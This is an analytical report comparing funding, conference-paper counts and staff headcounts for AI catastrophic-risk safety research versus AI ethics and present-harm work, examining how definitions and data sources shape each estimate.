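The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British body that backs risky projects, set aside £59 million for one catastrophic-risk programme, Safeguarded AI. The programme's original plan was to build AI systems that could prove mathematically that their actions would stay within safe limits. One AI would propose an action, and another program would check it against a detailed model of the world. For example, before an AI running part of an electricity grid made a change, it would have to show that the change could not overload a line.

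A single ARIA programme is larger than both UKRI programmes. But UKRI's total budget was £8.8 billion in 2025–26, and its ordinary grants to law, sociology and computer science departments may fund a lot of work on AI's harms. Nobody has measured what share of the budget goes to such work, but 1% would be £88 million, more than the AI Security Institute received.

The European Commission has said it puts about €1 billion a year into AI through Horizon Europe, its main research programme, and a companion programme for digital technology. Most of that is for developing and using AI. Horizon Europe has also funded work on particular harms, including a 2021 call for projects on gender, racial and other biases in AI, but the Commission doesn't publish a total for trustworthy or fair AI. Britain pays to take part, which creates another risk of double counting. DSIT budgeted £2.7 billion for EU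 programmes in 2025–26, and British universities may receive some of that money as EU grants.

Governments also spend money on present harms through regulators that enforce existing law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* shows that the US bill that funds NIST and NSF also funds the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The commission handles complaints of discrimination at work, including those from applicants rejected by software. Data protection authorities in Europe do similar work on privacy.

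Most counts of present-harm work would exclude enforcement because it isn't research, policy or advocacy. I think that is the right choice for comparing research effort, but it would make a government with strong regulators and no fairness programme seem to be doing nothing. Counts of catastrophic-risk work don't have the same gap, because that field has no long-established regulators.

### Did government money overtake philanthropy?

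The idea that governments overtook philanthropists as funders around 2023 comes mainly from a database of the history of AI safety, published in 2026. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, with a source and a confidence rating for each. These include 79 grants and public programmes with stated amounts, totalling about $764 million.

To avoid counting money twice, the compiler kept the $764 million total separate from funders' annual totals, pledges, organizations' yearly budgets, and the $268 million that investors put into safety companies. This is sensible, but it means the total covers only items with an amount attached and omits some funders' grants.

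| Source of money | Amount in the database, 2005 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $415 million |
| Governments | $339 million |
| Companies | $9 million |

Philanthropy is still ahead over the whole period, so the claim can only apply to recent years. The database lists about $242 million for 2022 and 2023. In 2023 the UK announced £100 million, which the compiler valued at $125 million, for the taskforce that became its safety institute, and NSF announced $20 million. These two public programmes account for roughly $145 million of the total.

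The result for 2023 therefore depends on the British programme. Without it, public money would have been $20 million, less than half of the $42 million the database lists for the Survival and Flourishing Fund alone. The compiler counted the £100 million in 2023, although the government was to spend it over time, and entered other multi-year programmes the same way, including Canada's five years of funding.

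Governments' share looks larger for 2024 to mid-2026, at about $194 million out of $335 million, mainly because the database is missing many philanthropic grants. It contains only about $132 million of them for that period, because the compiler found few itemized grants from Coefficient Giving and no AI total for 2025. Coefficient Giving's own figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million, nearly four times the database's philanthropic total.

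The government total is also incomplete because the compiler left out the UK institute's yearly budgets for 2024–25 and 2025–26. Together these came to roughly £116 million ($145 million at the database's exchange rate), if the 2024–25 budget was about £50 million. Adding them raises government money for the period to about $339 million, though some of the increase may repeat the £100 million already counted for 2023. Coefficient Giving alone committed about 50% more than this higher total.

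Several smaller problems affect the totals in both directions:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund's entries include its grants to other causes.
- About $34 million of the British total is for the Alignment Project, which OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences also help to fund.
- A $10 million US military programme on protecting machine learning from deceptive inputs counts as safety, although many people would call it ordinary security research.
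- The compiler searched recent years more thoroughly than early ones, so some of the apparent growth comes from better records.
- Recipients appear only in free text, which makes regranting hard to trace.

Governments probably announced more money for AI safety in 2023 than philanthropists granted, but they are very unlikely to have stayed ahead since. The institutes' budgets and ARIA's programme, spread over four years, came to about $135 million in 2025, compared with $420–550 million from philanthropists. The extra £120 million for the UK institute would narrow that gap, but philanthropists committed more than $1 billion in 2026.

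The database does not cover fairness, privacy or labour, so it cannot show whether governments spend more on one agenda than the other. The official figures below cover both, but they leave out most public spending on present harms because it has no separate budget.

### Official figures side by side

| Body | Official figure | Period | Yearly equivalent | Stated remit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million, budgeted | 2025–26 | £66 million | Testing advanced AI and researching its serious risks |
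| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million, budgeted | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60 million | As above |
| UK AI Security Institute, extra money | £120 million, announced | Not stated | £40 million if spread over three years | Testing new systems and developing technical standards |
| US AI centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Up to $10 million, appropriated; NIST reports $11.0 million | Fiscal 2026 | $10–11 million | Testing commercial AI, voluntary standards and contact with industry |
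| US AI centre, proposed | $28.0 million, requested and not approved | Fiscal 2027 | $28 million | Promoting American AI; testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats |
| NIST, all AI research | At least $55 million, appropriated, including the US centre's $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | $55 million | AI research and measurement |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million, budgeted | Five years | C$10 million | Research on the risks of advanced AI |
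| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million, budgeted | Four years | A$7.5 million | Testing and monitoring AI's abilities, risks and harms |
| EU AI Office, outside experts | €9.08 million, tendered | Three years | €3 million | Assessing risks from general-purpose models |
| NSF fairness programme with Amazon | $20 million, planned, half from Amazon | Three years from 2019 | $6.7 million | Fairer and more explainable AI |
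| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million, planned, $5 million from Open Philanthropy | 2023 and 2024 | $10 million | Safety of systems that use machine learning |
| UKRI, Responsible AI UK | £31 million, announced | From 2023 | £6 million if spread over five years | Responsible and trustworthy AI |
| UKRI, Bridging Responsible AI Divides | £15.9 million, announced | 2022 to 2028 | £2.7 million | Arts and humanities research on responsible AI |
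| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million, announced | From 2024 | £15 million if spread over four years | AI with mathematical safety guarantees |

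## How many research papers does each agenda produce?

Government budgets seldom separate work on present harms from work on catastrophic risk. Papers are easier to separate because a researcher can apply the same test to every paper a conference accepts. Several groups have counted papers this way since 2024. Most counted "AI ethics" and "AI safety" papers, which are not the same as papers on present harms and catastrophic risk. The two fields have almost the same number of papers in one count, but ethics has nearly twice as many in another that covers the same six years.

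### Three ways to sort papers

A keyword search takes the least work of any method. A program keeps every paper that contains at least one term from a list of those the field uses. But many of these terms have several meanings. Silva and Oduro point out that "alignment" can refer to an AI system's values or to lining up two images, and "bias" can be social or statistical.

Roytburg and Miller tested their keyword lists on 225 papers they had labeled by hand, a third on safety, a third on ethics and a third on neither. The safety list caught 91% of the safety papers but also let through 41% of the papers it should have rejected. The ethics list caught 80% of the ethics papers and let through 56% of the papers it should have rejected. With error rates this high, a keyword count alone is close to useless in a field where most papers are about something else.

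Another method uses a program to group papers that cite one another into clusters, and an analyst then picks the clusters on the topic. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) did this for robustness, interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system what people want it to achieve). The clusters don't depend on papers' wording, but the method can miss relevant papers. A study of racial bias in hospital software may mostly cite medical papers and end up in a medical cluster.

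In the newest counts, a language model sorts papers into categories using their titles and abstracts, along with written definitions. It can usually distinguish which sense of "alignment" a paper uses. The results still depend on the definitions, and the model can miss anything that appears only in the body of a paper.

### Georgetown's 2%

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) that about 30,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. This early estimate has been widely reported.

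To identify articles about safety, analysts first labeled a sample by hand. They then collected simple rules, many based on keywords, for predicting which articles were about safety, and kept a rule only if at least 74% of the articles it picked out were about safety. They used these rules to label a much larger set of articles. ETO trained a classifier on those rough labels and ran it on the English-language AI articles in its database. According to Semafor, the database holds 260 million scholarly articles of all kinds.

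ETO deliberately defines safety research broadly, as work on getting AI systems to do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes research on robustness, explainability, alignment with human values, unwanted bias, and methods for making a system meet a particular standard of fairness. Algorithmic fairness and gender bias were among the prominent research clusters that ETO listed in 2024. ETO excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, most public policy research, and arguments about what fairness ought to mean.

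People who quote the 2% as the share of research on catastrophic risk are therefore misreading it. It includes a good deal of present-harm work, which nobody can subtract from the published total.

Semafor also reported that the Georgetown centre to which ETO belongs had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, which might make a reader suspicious of the finding that safety gets little attention. The definition of safety counts against that suspicion because it includes fairness and explainability. A narrower definition would have made safety look more neglected.

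A six-year average also doesn't show growth. The number of safety articles more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, while AI research as a whole more than doubled, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Safety's share of annual output could therefore have roughly doubled.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025) moved the window forward a year, to 2018–2023, and found about 45,000 articles, still about 2%. In 2026 ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* moved it again, to 2019–2024. The current tables give counts by country but no world total, which can be estimated from the American figures. ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with an author at an American organization, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The matching table for all AI research lists 261,681 American articles, or 14% of the total, which implies about 1.9 million worldwide.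 Safety's share would then be about 3%, or between 2.8% and 3.2% allowing for rounding.

The rise from 2% to 3% may not be real growth. American organizations contributed to 30% of the 45,000 articles in the 2025 edition, or about 13,500. The later window has fewer such articles, although American output was growing. ETO has improved its data on authors' affiliations and expanded its classification of research fields, so the editions aren't strictly comparable.

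In the same tables, safety makes up about 4.5% of American AI articles and 1.5% of Chinese ones, though ETO omits articles published only in Chinese.

### Roytburg and Miller's near tie

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine were general conferences on machine learning or language processing. The other three were FAccT and AIES, the main ethics conferences, and a smaller one on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The keyword lists cut the total to 11,831. Roytburg and Miller then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out the papers that were mainly about ethics or safety, which left 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

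Of the 6,442 papers, 2,874 were labeled safety, 2,959 ethics and 609 mixed. Roytburg and Miller assigned these labels by keyword, not with the model. A paper was safety if all its matches came from the safety list, ethics if all came from the ethics list, and mixed if it matched both.

The "mixed" label therefore depends on the words a paper uses. A fairness paper that mentions red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) would count as mixed even if it had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The count of mixed papers would also miss a paper that helped with both agendas but used only one field's terms. The safety list also includes general words such as "testing" and "validation".

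The two fields would probably not remain nearly tied with another year of data. The databases that Roytburg and Miller used did not yet include the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. Silva and Oduro counted 8,616 main-track papers at those conferences that year, when safety was growing fastest. Ethics led by only 85 papers, so including the missing papers would very likely have put safety ahead.

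### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller mainly wanted to know whether the two fields work together. They drew a network of authors, linking any two who had written a paper together. Of the 20,690 authors in the collection, they included only the 4,564 with at least two papers, to keep the network manageable.

They then measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the percentage of lines that join two authors from the same field. It was 83.1%.

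Roytburg and Miller's separate figures for the two fields, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, imply that out of every 1,000 lines, about 469 join two safety authors, 362 join two ethics authors and 169 join one of each. Safety's 73.5% is 469 divided by the 638 lines that involve any safety author, and the figure for ethics works the same way. If authors had picked partners without regard to field, about half of the lines would have joined people from the same one. The actual share, 83%, is well above chance, which Roytburg and Miller confirmed by shuffling the labels at random many times, but it is still far from complete separation.

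The 83.1% seems to leave out the authors most likely to work with both fields. Of the 4,564 authors, 2,328, or 51%, had used terms from both lists and were counted as mixed. The lines add up without them, and Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration between people who work exclusively on one side. The figure would then describe only the other 2,236 authors.

Their other measures give weaker support for a divide:

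- Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics author were connected, against 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were connected. By this measure ethics researchers are no closer to one another than they are to safety researchers, so part of the distance comes from ethics being a scattered field.
- The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection is fragile. With shuffled labels the figure was 86.4%. A network with a few very prolific authors would look much the same whatever the subject.

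Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The two counts are close because of how the researchers assembled the collection, so they are not evidence that the fields produce equal numbers of papers. A language model scored the full text of each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. By these scores, 95.4% of the papers did almost none of either. Of the remaining 163, 72 acknowledged the other field without really connecting with it, 59 tried to bridge the two, and 32 attacked the other field.

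Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the 95.4% "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields. Their scoring can't show whether a paper's silence is deliberate. A paper on error rates in face recognition has no particular reason to discuss AI takeover, and it would score the same whether its author despised the subject or had never thought about it. It would help to know how often papers in other neighbouring fields, such as labour economics and labour law, discuss each other. The 32 hostile papers are under 1% of the collection, which suggests that the public quarrel is mostly outside academic papers.

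### When safety overtook ethics

The most detailed count is from November 2026. Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model first sorted the papers into four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, and general machine learning. They told it to favour ethics or safety when in doubt, because a later step could remove wrongly included papers but couldn't recover missed ones. This gave 5,202 ethics papers and 3,172 safety papers. A second model then rated how central the concern was to each paper and removed those where it was minor, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

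Ethics papers therefore outnumber safety papers by almost two to one over the six years, but most of the gap comes from the early years. There were 318 ethics papers and 34 safety papers in 2020, and 1,213 ethics papers and 1,282 safety papers in 2025. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, while the share for ethics stayed between 5% and 7%.

Safety overtook ethics even though the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, growing faster than the total number of accepted papers, which nearly tripled. The distraction argument gets some support if we count only the general machine-learning and language conferences, where ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025 and safety reached 6.4%. But the total number of papers there was growing fast, so the falling share doesn't show that anyone left ethics for safety.

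Safety's lead in 2025 was 69 papers, and the crossover could depend on the step that dropped marginal papers, which was the least reliable part of the method. When Silva and Oduro repeated that step with a model from another company, the two models agreed on 85% of papers. Most papers passed, so much of that agreement would have happened by chance. The score that corrects for this was 0.46, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the researchers looked at 34 papers on which the models disagreed and sided with the study's model on 29. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check could not detect papers that both models got wrong.

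Small changes of definition would affect the counts more than classification errors would. About 22% of the ethics papers are about privacy, and about a third of the 2025 safety papers are about understanding how models work. Counting either group elsewhere would change the 2025 totals by hundreds of papers. The year in which safety passed ethics is therefore uncertain, but the 38-fold increase in safety papers is too large for any reasonable change of definition to eliminate.

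A larger problem for anyone comparing the two agendas is what the papers are about.

| Topic in Silva and Oduro's count | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|
| **Safety papers** | **2,182** |
| Interpretability | 761 |
| Red teaming | 422 |
| Alignment training | 398 |
| Dangerous capabilities, deception, control and biological risk together | 28 |
| **Ethics papers** | **4,226** |
| Fairness and discrimination | 1,778 |
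| Privacy | 949 |
| Misinformation and public debate | 187 |
| Labour and data work | 58 |
| Surveillance and policing | 27 |

The topics that catastrophic-risk campaigners stress in public make up 1.3% of the safety papers. Job loss and surveillance, two of the main complaints of people who campaign on present harms, make up about 2% of the ethics papers. Most conference papers in both fields address technical problems that a computer scientist can study with a dataset and a model.

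The mix of safety papers also changed as the field grew. In 2020 more than half were about understanding models. By 2025, 60% were about attacking models, defending them, limiting what they can do or testing them for threats, and most of this work concerns language models. A company that sells a chatbot needs it to resist users who try to trick it, even if the company isn't worried about extinction. The arrival of these products may have caused much of the growth in safety papers, which would make that growth weak evidence of increasing effort on catastrophic risk.

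### The figures for 2026

The latest figures come from an online tracker, published in August 2026, that covers papers accepted since 2019 at three machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its compilers used a language model to sort 55,794 papers by title and abstract, and counted 2,328 (4.2%) as safety papers.

| Year | Silva and Oduro, ten conferences | Tracker, three conferences |
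|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 (0.5%) | 26 (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 160 (1.5%) | 101 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 580 (4.0%) | 370 (4.2%) |
| 2025 | 1,282 (6.4%) | 744 (6.1%) |
| 2026 | Not covered | 999 (8.3%), without NeurIPS |

The percentages match closely, but the two counts don't independently confirm each other. Both groups used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and sorted papers into four classes with nearly identical names. If their shared definition of safety is too broad or too narrow, both counts are wrong in the same direction.

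The tracker also has a class for ethics and fairness, but the compilers' write-up gives totals only for safety, so it doesn't show whether safety's lead grew in 2026. With safety at 8.3%, ethics would have needed to grow a lot at these conferences to keep up.

The compilers also searched the papers' first pages and acknowledgements for the names of listed safety organizations, training programmes and funders. Of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text they could get, about 600 (26%) had a confirmed link to at least one. That share fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. Open Philanthropy was the most thanked philanthropic funder, with 120 papers, compared with ten for the Long-Term Future Fund and eight for the Future of Life Institute.

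So only a small share of the published papers are linked to the philanthropic money that dominates the funding counts. The compilers estimate that their search missed around 10% of affiliations, which is too few to change the result. The share is small partly because university researchers on ordinary salaries have taken up the subject, much as one would expect from Leech's argument about academia.

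The funded organizations also often publish elsewhere, and many of the conference papers are only loosely connected with catastrophic risk. The compilers wanted to score each paper for its relevance to extinction-level risk but gave up because language models judged it badly. They counted 101 papers on dangerous capabilities, deception, control and biological risk, about 4% of the total. The counts therefore don't show that three-quarters of the research on catastrophic risk happens without dedicated funding.

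### Why the shares differ

| Count | Papers examined | Years | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, current tables | About 1.9 million | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 (3%), including work on bias | Not separated |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 | 2020–2025 | 2,874 (2.8%) | 2,959 (2.9%) |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 | 2020–2025 | 2,182 (3.1%) | 4,226 (6.1%) |
| Tracker of three conferences | 55,794 | 2019–2026 | 2,328 (4.2%) | No total published |

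Headline figures such as 2% and 8.3% differ mostly because they cover different years. In the tracker alone, safety's share of papers was 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 and 4.2% over the whole period. For 2019 to 2022, the years that overlap with ETO's original count, it was only 0.7%. On a single definition, the share grew more than tenfold, not fourfold as a comparison of the old 2% with the new 8.3% would suggest.

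From 2019 to 2024, the tracker found 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%, compared with ETO's 3% over the same years. ETO's share is higher because it defines safety more broadly, even though its total includes nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, most of which have little to do with safety.

The choice of conferences mainly affects the ethics count. About a third of Silva and Oduro's ethics papers appeared at three specialist ethics conferences, which published only 63 safety papers. Without those three, the ethics lead would be much narrower, with about 2,780 papers to safety's 2,119 over the six years. Roytburg and Miller's shares are low because more than half of their collection comes from an archive of language-processing papers that includes workshops and a secondary series called Findings. These add many papers to the total and fewer to either field, and Silva and Oduro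 left them out.

Silva and Oduro tested the effect of definitions by comparing labels for 4,317 papers that appear in both their collection and Roytburg and Miller's. They agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels. They classed 31% of those safety papers as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The next table applies the written definitions to four invented papers.

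| Subject of the paper | ETO | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing gender bias from software that ranks job applicants | Safety | Ethics | Ethics |
| Training a model on patients' records without exposing any patient | Usually excluded | Ethics, if it uses a listed phrase such as "data privacy" | Ethics |
| Helping a medical image classifier cope with an unfamiliar scanner | Safety | Safety | Neither |
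| Finding out how a language model stores facts | Safety | Safety | Safety |

Privacy papers may explain why Silva and Oduro, who searched a smaller collection, found over 1,200 more ethics papers than Roytburg and Miller. Almost half of the NeurIPS and ICML papers that Silva and Oduro class as ethics are about privacy. Many of these use technical terms for particular methods, so they could easily contain none of the phrases on Roytburg and Miller's list.

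Some counts put both agendas under a single label, which avoids having to separate them. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reported that leading conferences accepted 992 papers on responsible AI in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 29%. Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers rose by a factor of 3.6 in the same year. A combined count can grow steadily even when the balance between the agendas changes greatly.

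Finally, the counts differ in how central a topic has to be to a paper. If Silva and Oduro had stopped after the first step, they would have reported 45% more safety papers and 23% more ethics papers. A strict threshold therefore removes a larger share of safety papers than of ethics papers, probably because many machine-learning papers mention safety as one motive among several.

### What conference counts leave out

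Conferences suit computer scientists, who treat them as their main place to publish. Both agendas also depend on people who publish elsewhere.

Leaving out preprints and online posts reduces the count of catastrophic-risk work the most. In 2022 Thibodeau and colleagues surveyed people in the field, and about half said that the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, was their main place for sharing research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints because no peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety. Roytburg and Miller left them out because they have not been reviewed, many later become conference papers and would be counted twice, and there is no obvious way to find all the relevant ones.

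Company and institute reports are also missing. Developers usually publish the results of tests for dangerous biological knowledge in a long document released with the model. Hundreds of pages of test results may never become a conference paper, which is one reason biological risk appears only once among Silva and Oduro's safety papers.

Counts that leave out journals, books, law and social science undercount present-harm work the most. The conference counts omit the hospital audit by Obermeyer and colleagues, one of the best-known studies in the field, because it appeared in *Science*. They also omit Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, on racism in search engines, because it is a book. Legal scholars publish in law reviews, sociologists publish in their own journals, and many researchers who interview workers or benefit claimants present their findings at human-computer interaction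 conferences that the three conference-based counts leave out. ETO's count covers journals and isn't limited to chosen conferences, but its definition excludes most policy research and arguments about what counts as fair.

Counts that start in 2019 or 2020 also leave out some ethics research. FAccT and AIES both began in 2018, the year Buolamwini and Gebru published their study of face analysis. That year, the tracker's three conferences were still accepting almost no safety papers.

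Silva and Oduro's search probably missed more papers on present harms than on catastrophic risk, because law reviews and social science journals are numerous. It found 18 papers on discrimination and rights law in six years of conferences, which must be a small fraction of what lawyers have written on the subject. But the search may have missed a larger share of the work on catastrophic risk. It found 16 studies of deceptive models and ways to control them, although these topics are central to that agenda.

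## How many people work on each agenda?

The only detailed headcount covers work on reducing catastrophic risk. Stephen McAleese, who also compiled the 2024 funding table, estimated in September 2025 that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. Nobody appears to have counted people working on present harms in the same way, so any comparison has to use weaker evidence, such as conference records and author lists.

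### How McAleese reached 1,100

McAleese used web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, to list 70 technical and 45 non-technical organizations. McAleese then estimated how many full-time people worked on safety at each one from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and described the final figures as intuitive guesses.

The lists include more than researchers. Constellation, which runs a shared office for people in the field, has 18 FTEs on the technical list, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy has 15 on the non-technical one. The lists also contain a few errors. For example, one research group appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, and McAleese agreed to remove the duplicate after a reader noticed it.

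For several organizations there is another figure to compare:

| Organization | McAleese's FTEs | Other figure |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 10 | About 18, according to one of its researchers |
| Google DeepMind, technical staff | 30 | More than 40, according to a reader |
| UK AI Security Institute | 75 | Over 100 technical staff alone, according to the government in 2026 |
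| OpenAI | 25 | About 200, according to the chair of its safety committee in 2026 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | 25 | Perhaps 6, if a quarter of its work is relevant, as one of its researchers suggested |

Four of the five suggest that McAleese's numbers are too low, although the institute and OpenAI figures are from 2026 and some of those staff may have joined since McAleese's count. The OpenAI figure is higher mostly because its 200 people do a much wider range of safety work than McAleese counted.

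McAleese's entries for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta total only 110. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

### What the lists leave out, and what they include

The Berkeley researcher mainly objected that McAleese had counted the staff of AI safety organizations rather than the people who do AI safety work. Many academics work on safety in departments that aren't labeled AI safety. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of someone who spends half the week testing language models for ordinary abilities and the other half working on new alignment methods. The lists would miss that person.

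Conference papers suggest that this group is large. About three-quarters of the safety papers in the three-conference tracker had no confirmed link to the organized field, and most of their authors are probably missing from McAleese's lists too.

The same critic said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that call themselves AI safety groups. The technical list has one Chinese entry, a Peking University group with 10 FTEs. Together with four Chinese organizations on the non-technical list, it accounts for about 45 of the 1,100 FTEs, or 4%. McAleese replied by inviting suggestions for more organizations.

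Another suggestion was to add university programmes on "responsible AI", such as one at Carnegie Mellon. That would bring in more present-harm work. The non-technical list already includes 15 FTEs each for the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies how data and AI affect people, and both are better known for work on present harms. AI Now is also a Humanity AI grantee, so it can be counted as present-harm work in a count of money and as catastrophic-risk work in a count of people.

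The researcher at the Leverhulme Centre thought the list counted too many staff at broad institutes like Ada, and McAleese accepted that some of the figures might be too high. Removing AI Now and Ada and reducing the Leverhulme Centre's count to a quarter would lower the non-technical total from 489 to about 440. That reduction is small compared with the number of people the lists probably miss.

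The European AI Office could make a bigger difference. It is the largest non-technical entry, with 50 FTEs, and its remit covers both agendas.

### Did the field nearly triple in three years?

The rise from 400 to 1,100 reflects both growth and changes in what McAleese counted. In 2022, after readers complained that the non-technical figures were too high, McAleese cut the Leverhulme Centre's count to four FTEs, but the 2025 list gives it 25. Organizations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 non-technical FTEs on the 2025 list, nearly three times the 100 that McAleese estimated in 2022. Some of them have certainly hired people since, but the Leverhulme entry shows that part of the increase came from looser counting.

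McAleese's new data include more than 100 technical staff for 2016, up from fewer than 50 in the old data. One reader suggested that McAleese keeps finding people who had been in the field for years, and that the 2025 figure was therefore probably too low by 50–100%.

McAleese gave two reasons for the higher figures. The new list had more organizations, which fits the reader's theory, and the new model of past staffing was simpler. The old model assumed that each organization began with one person and grew steadily, while the new one gives each organization its current staff for every year since its founding. The new model therefore shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety staff in 2010, the year it began. This inflates the early years but not 2025, which weakens the reader's inference. It also makes McAleese's growth rate for technical staff, 21% a year, too low.

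### Other estimates of the same field

Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, also estimated about 400 FTEs, with a range of 200 to 1,000. This estimate is not fully independent of McAleese's 2022 figure, because Hilton averaged three estimates and adapted one of them from McAleese's. The other two came from a database of people and organizations and from Gavin Leech's method of crediting academics for part of their work.

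Leech's method gave the highest figure for technical work, 580 FTEs, compared with 196 from the database and 267 from McAleese's list. Hilton left out people who were still training and those whose work on AI ethics might help indirectly. Including support staff would have added roughly 800 people, but that figure is very uncertain, with a range of 2 to 2,357.

McAleese doesn't appear to have published an update for 2026. If technical staff kept growing at 21% a year and non-technical staff at about 30%, the rates in McAleese's data, the total would reach roughly 1,400 by December 2026.

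The main rival figure comes from Zershaaneh Qureshi, who wrote in 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (February 2026) that 1,100 might be an undercount and that a few thousand people were probably focused on the most important risks. Qureshi argued that McAleese had included only organizations that explicitly call themselves AI safety groups. McAleese's count does include AI Now and Ada, which don't, but Qureshi is right that it misses people. 80,000 Hours had no obvious motive to exaggerate, since it encourages people to work on these risks and a larger field slightly weakens its case.

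The organization's own publications disagree, however. 80,000 Hours' undated guide *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, and only tens on many of the other risks. Those other risks could hardly make up the difference between 1,000 and a few thousand. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, was confident that thousands of people, though not tens of thousands, worked on misalignment. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates, which were not yet published.

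Alumni numbers from training programmes are a rough check on the size of the field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, which has run introductory courses since 2021, now have full-time jobs in AI safety. If the whole field had 1,100 people, about nine in ten would be BlueDot alumni, which is hard to believe because many of the organizations are older than BlueDot. Either the field is much larger or BlueDot uses a looser definition of an AI safety job.

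The same article reports an estimate that about 2,000 research fellows and 300 other fellows will train in the field in 2026. If each fellowship lasted three months, together they would equal 575 FTEs, more than half of McAleese's total. Hilton's rules would exclude most of the fellows as trainees, although some produce research.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* instead sorts the field by research topic. Its compilers say they spent only about two hours on each entry, so their staff estimates are loose. For example, they put 10–100 full-time equivalents on monitoring the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer. Adding up the estimates across topics would also count some people several times.

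The evidence is consistent with about 1,400 to 3,000 FTEs working on catastrophic risk in late 2026. The lower end is McAleese's count carried forward, and the upper end allows for academics and groups his count missed.

### Clues to the size of the present-harm field

McAleese could start from a list of organizations that mostly share a label and know one another. People who work on present harms include law professors, trade union researchers, journalists, civil rights lawyers and company staff, many of whom spend only part of their time on AI. A list of organizations would miss most of them.

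The best-known institutes are small. McAleese estimated that AI Now and Ada each had 15 people, and 20 institutes of that size would employ 300. Universities probably add more, but academics usually spend only part of their time on the subject. Abdalla and Abdalla found 49 such professors in four computer science departments, who would amount to about 10 full-time equivalents if each spent a fifth of the week on AI ethics.

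Conference records cover more people. The organizers of FAccT (2026) received 985 full papers, up 21% from 2025, and accepted 325. They recruited 640 reviewers and 126 area chairs, who oversee the reviewing. At three or four authors each, the submissions would list 3,000–4,000 names, some of them more than once.

Reviewing for FAccT is a poor sign of how much someone works on the subject. The conference required authors to sign up to review, and the average reviewer handled 4.4 papers, which could take a week or two. Some of the research also serves both agendas, including work on evaluation, which was the largest of the conference's six areas with 115 accepted papers.

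Attendance figures are even harder to use. ACM's press release *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens to Shape the Future* (2025), issued before the 2025 conference, gave an expected attendance of more than 500. The sessions were also streamed online, and Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025) warns that virtual and hybrid formats make such figures hard to interpret.

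ICML (2026), a general machine-learning conference, had 20,456 in-person attendees. About two-thirds of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's count appeared at general conferences, so conference attendance doesn't show that ethics is a fortieth of the size of machine learning. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety, so that field has no equivalent of FAccT to compare.

Paper totals are a better guide than attendance to the size of the AIES community. Roytburg and Miller collected 583 papers from AIES and 890 from FAccT between 2020 and 2025. Adding the AIES and FAccT communities together would count many people twice.

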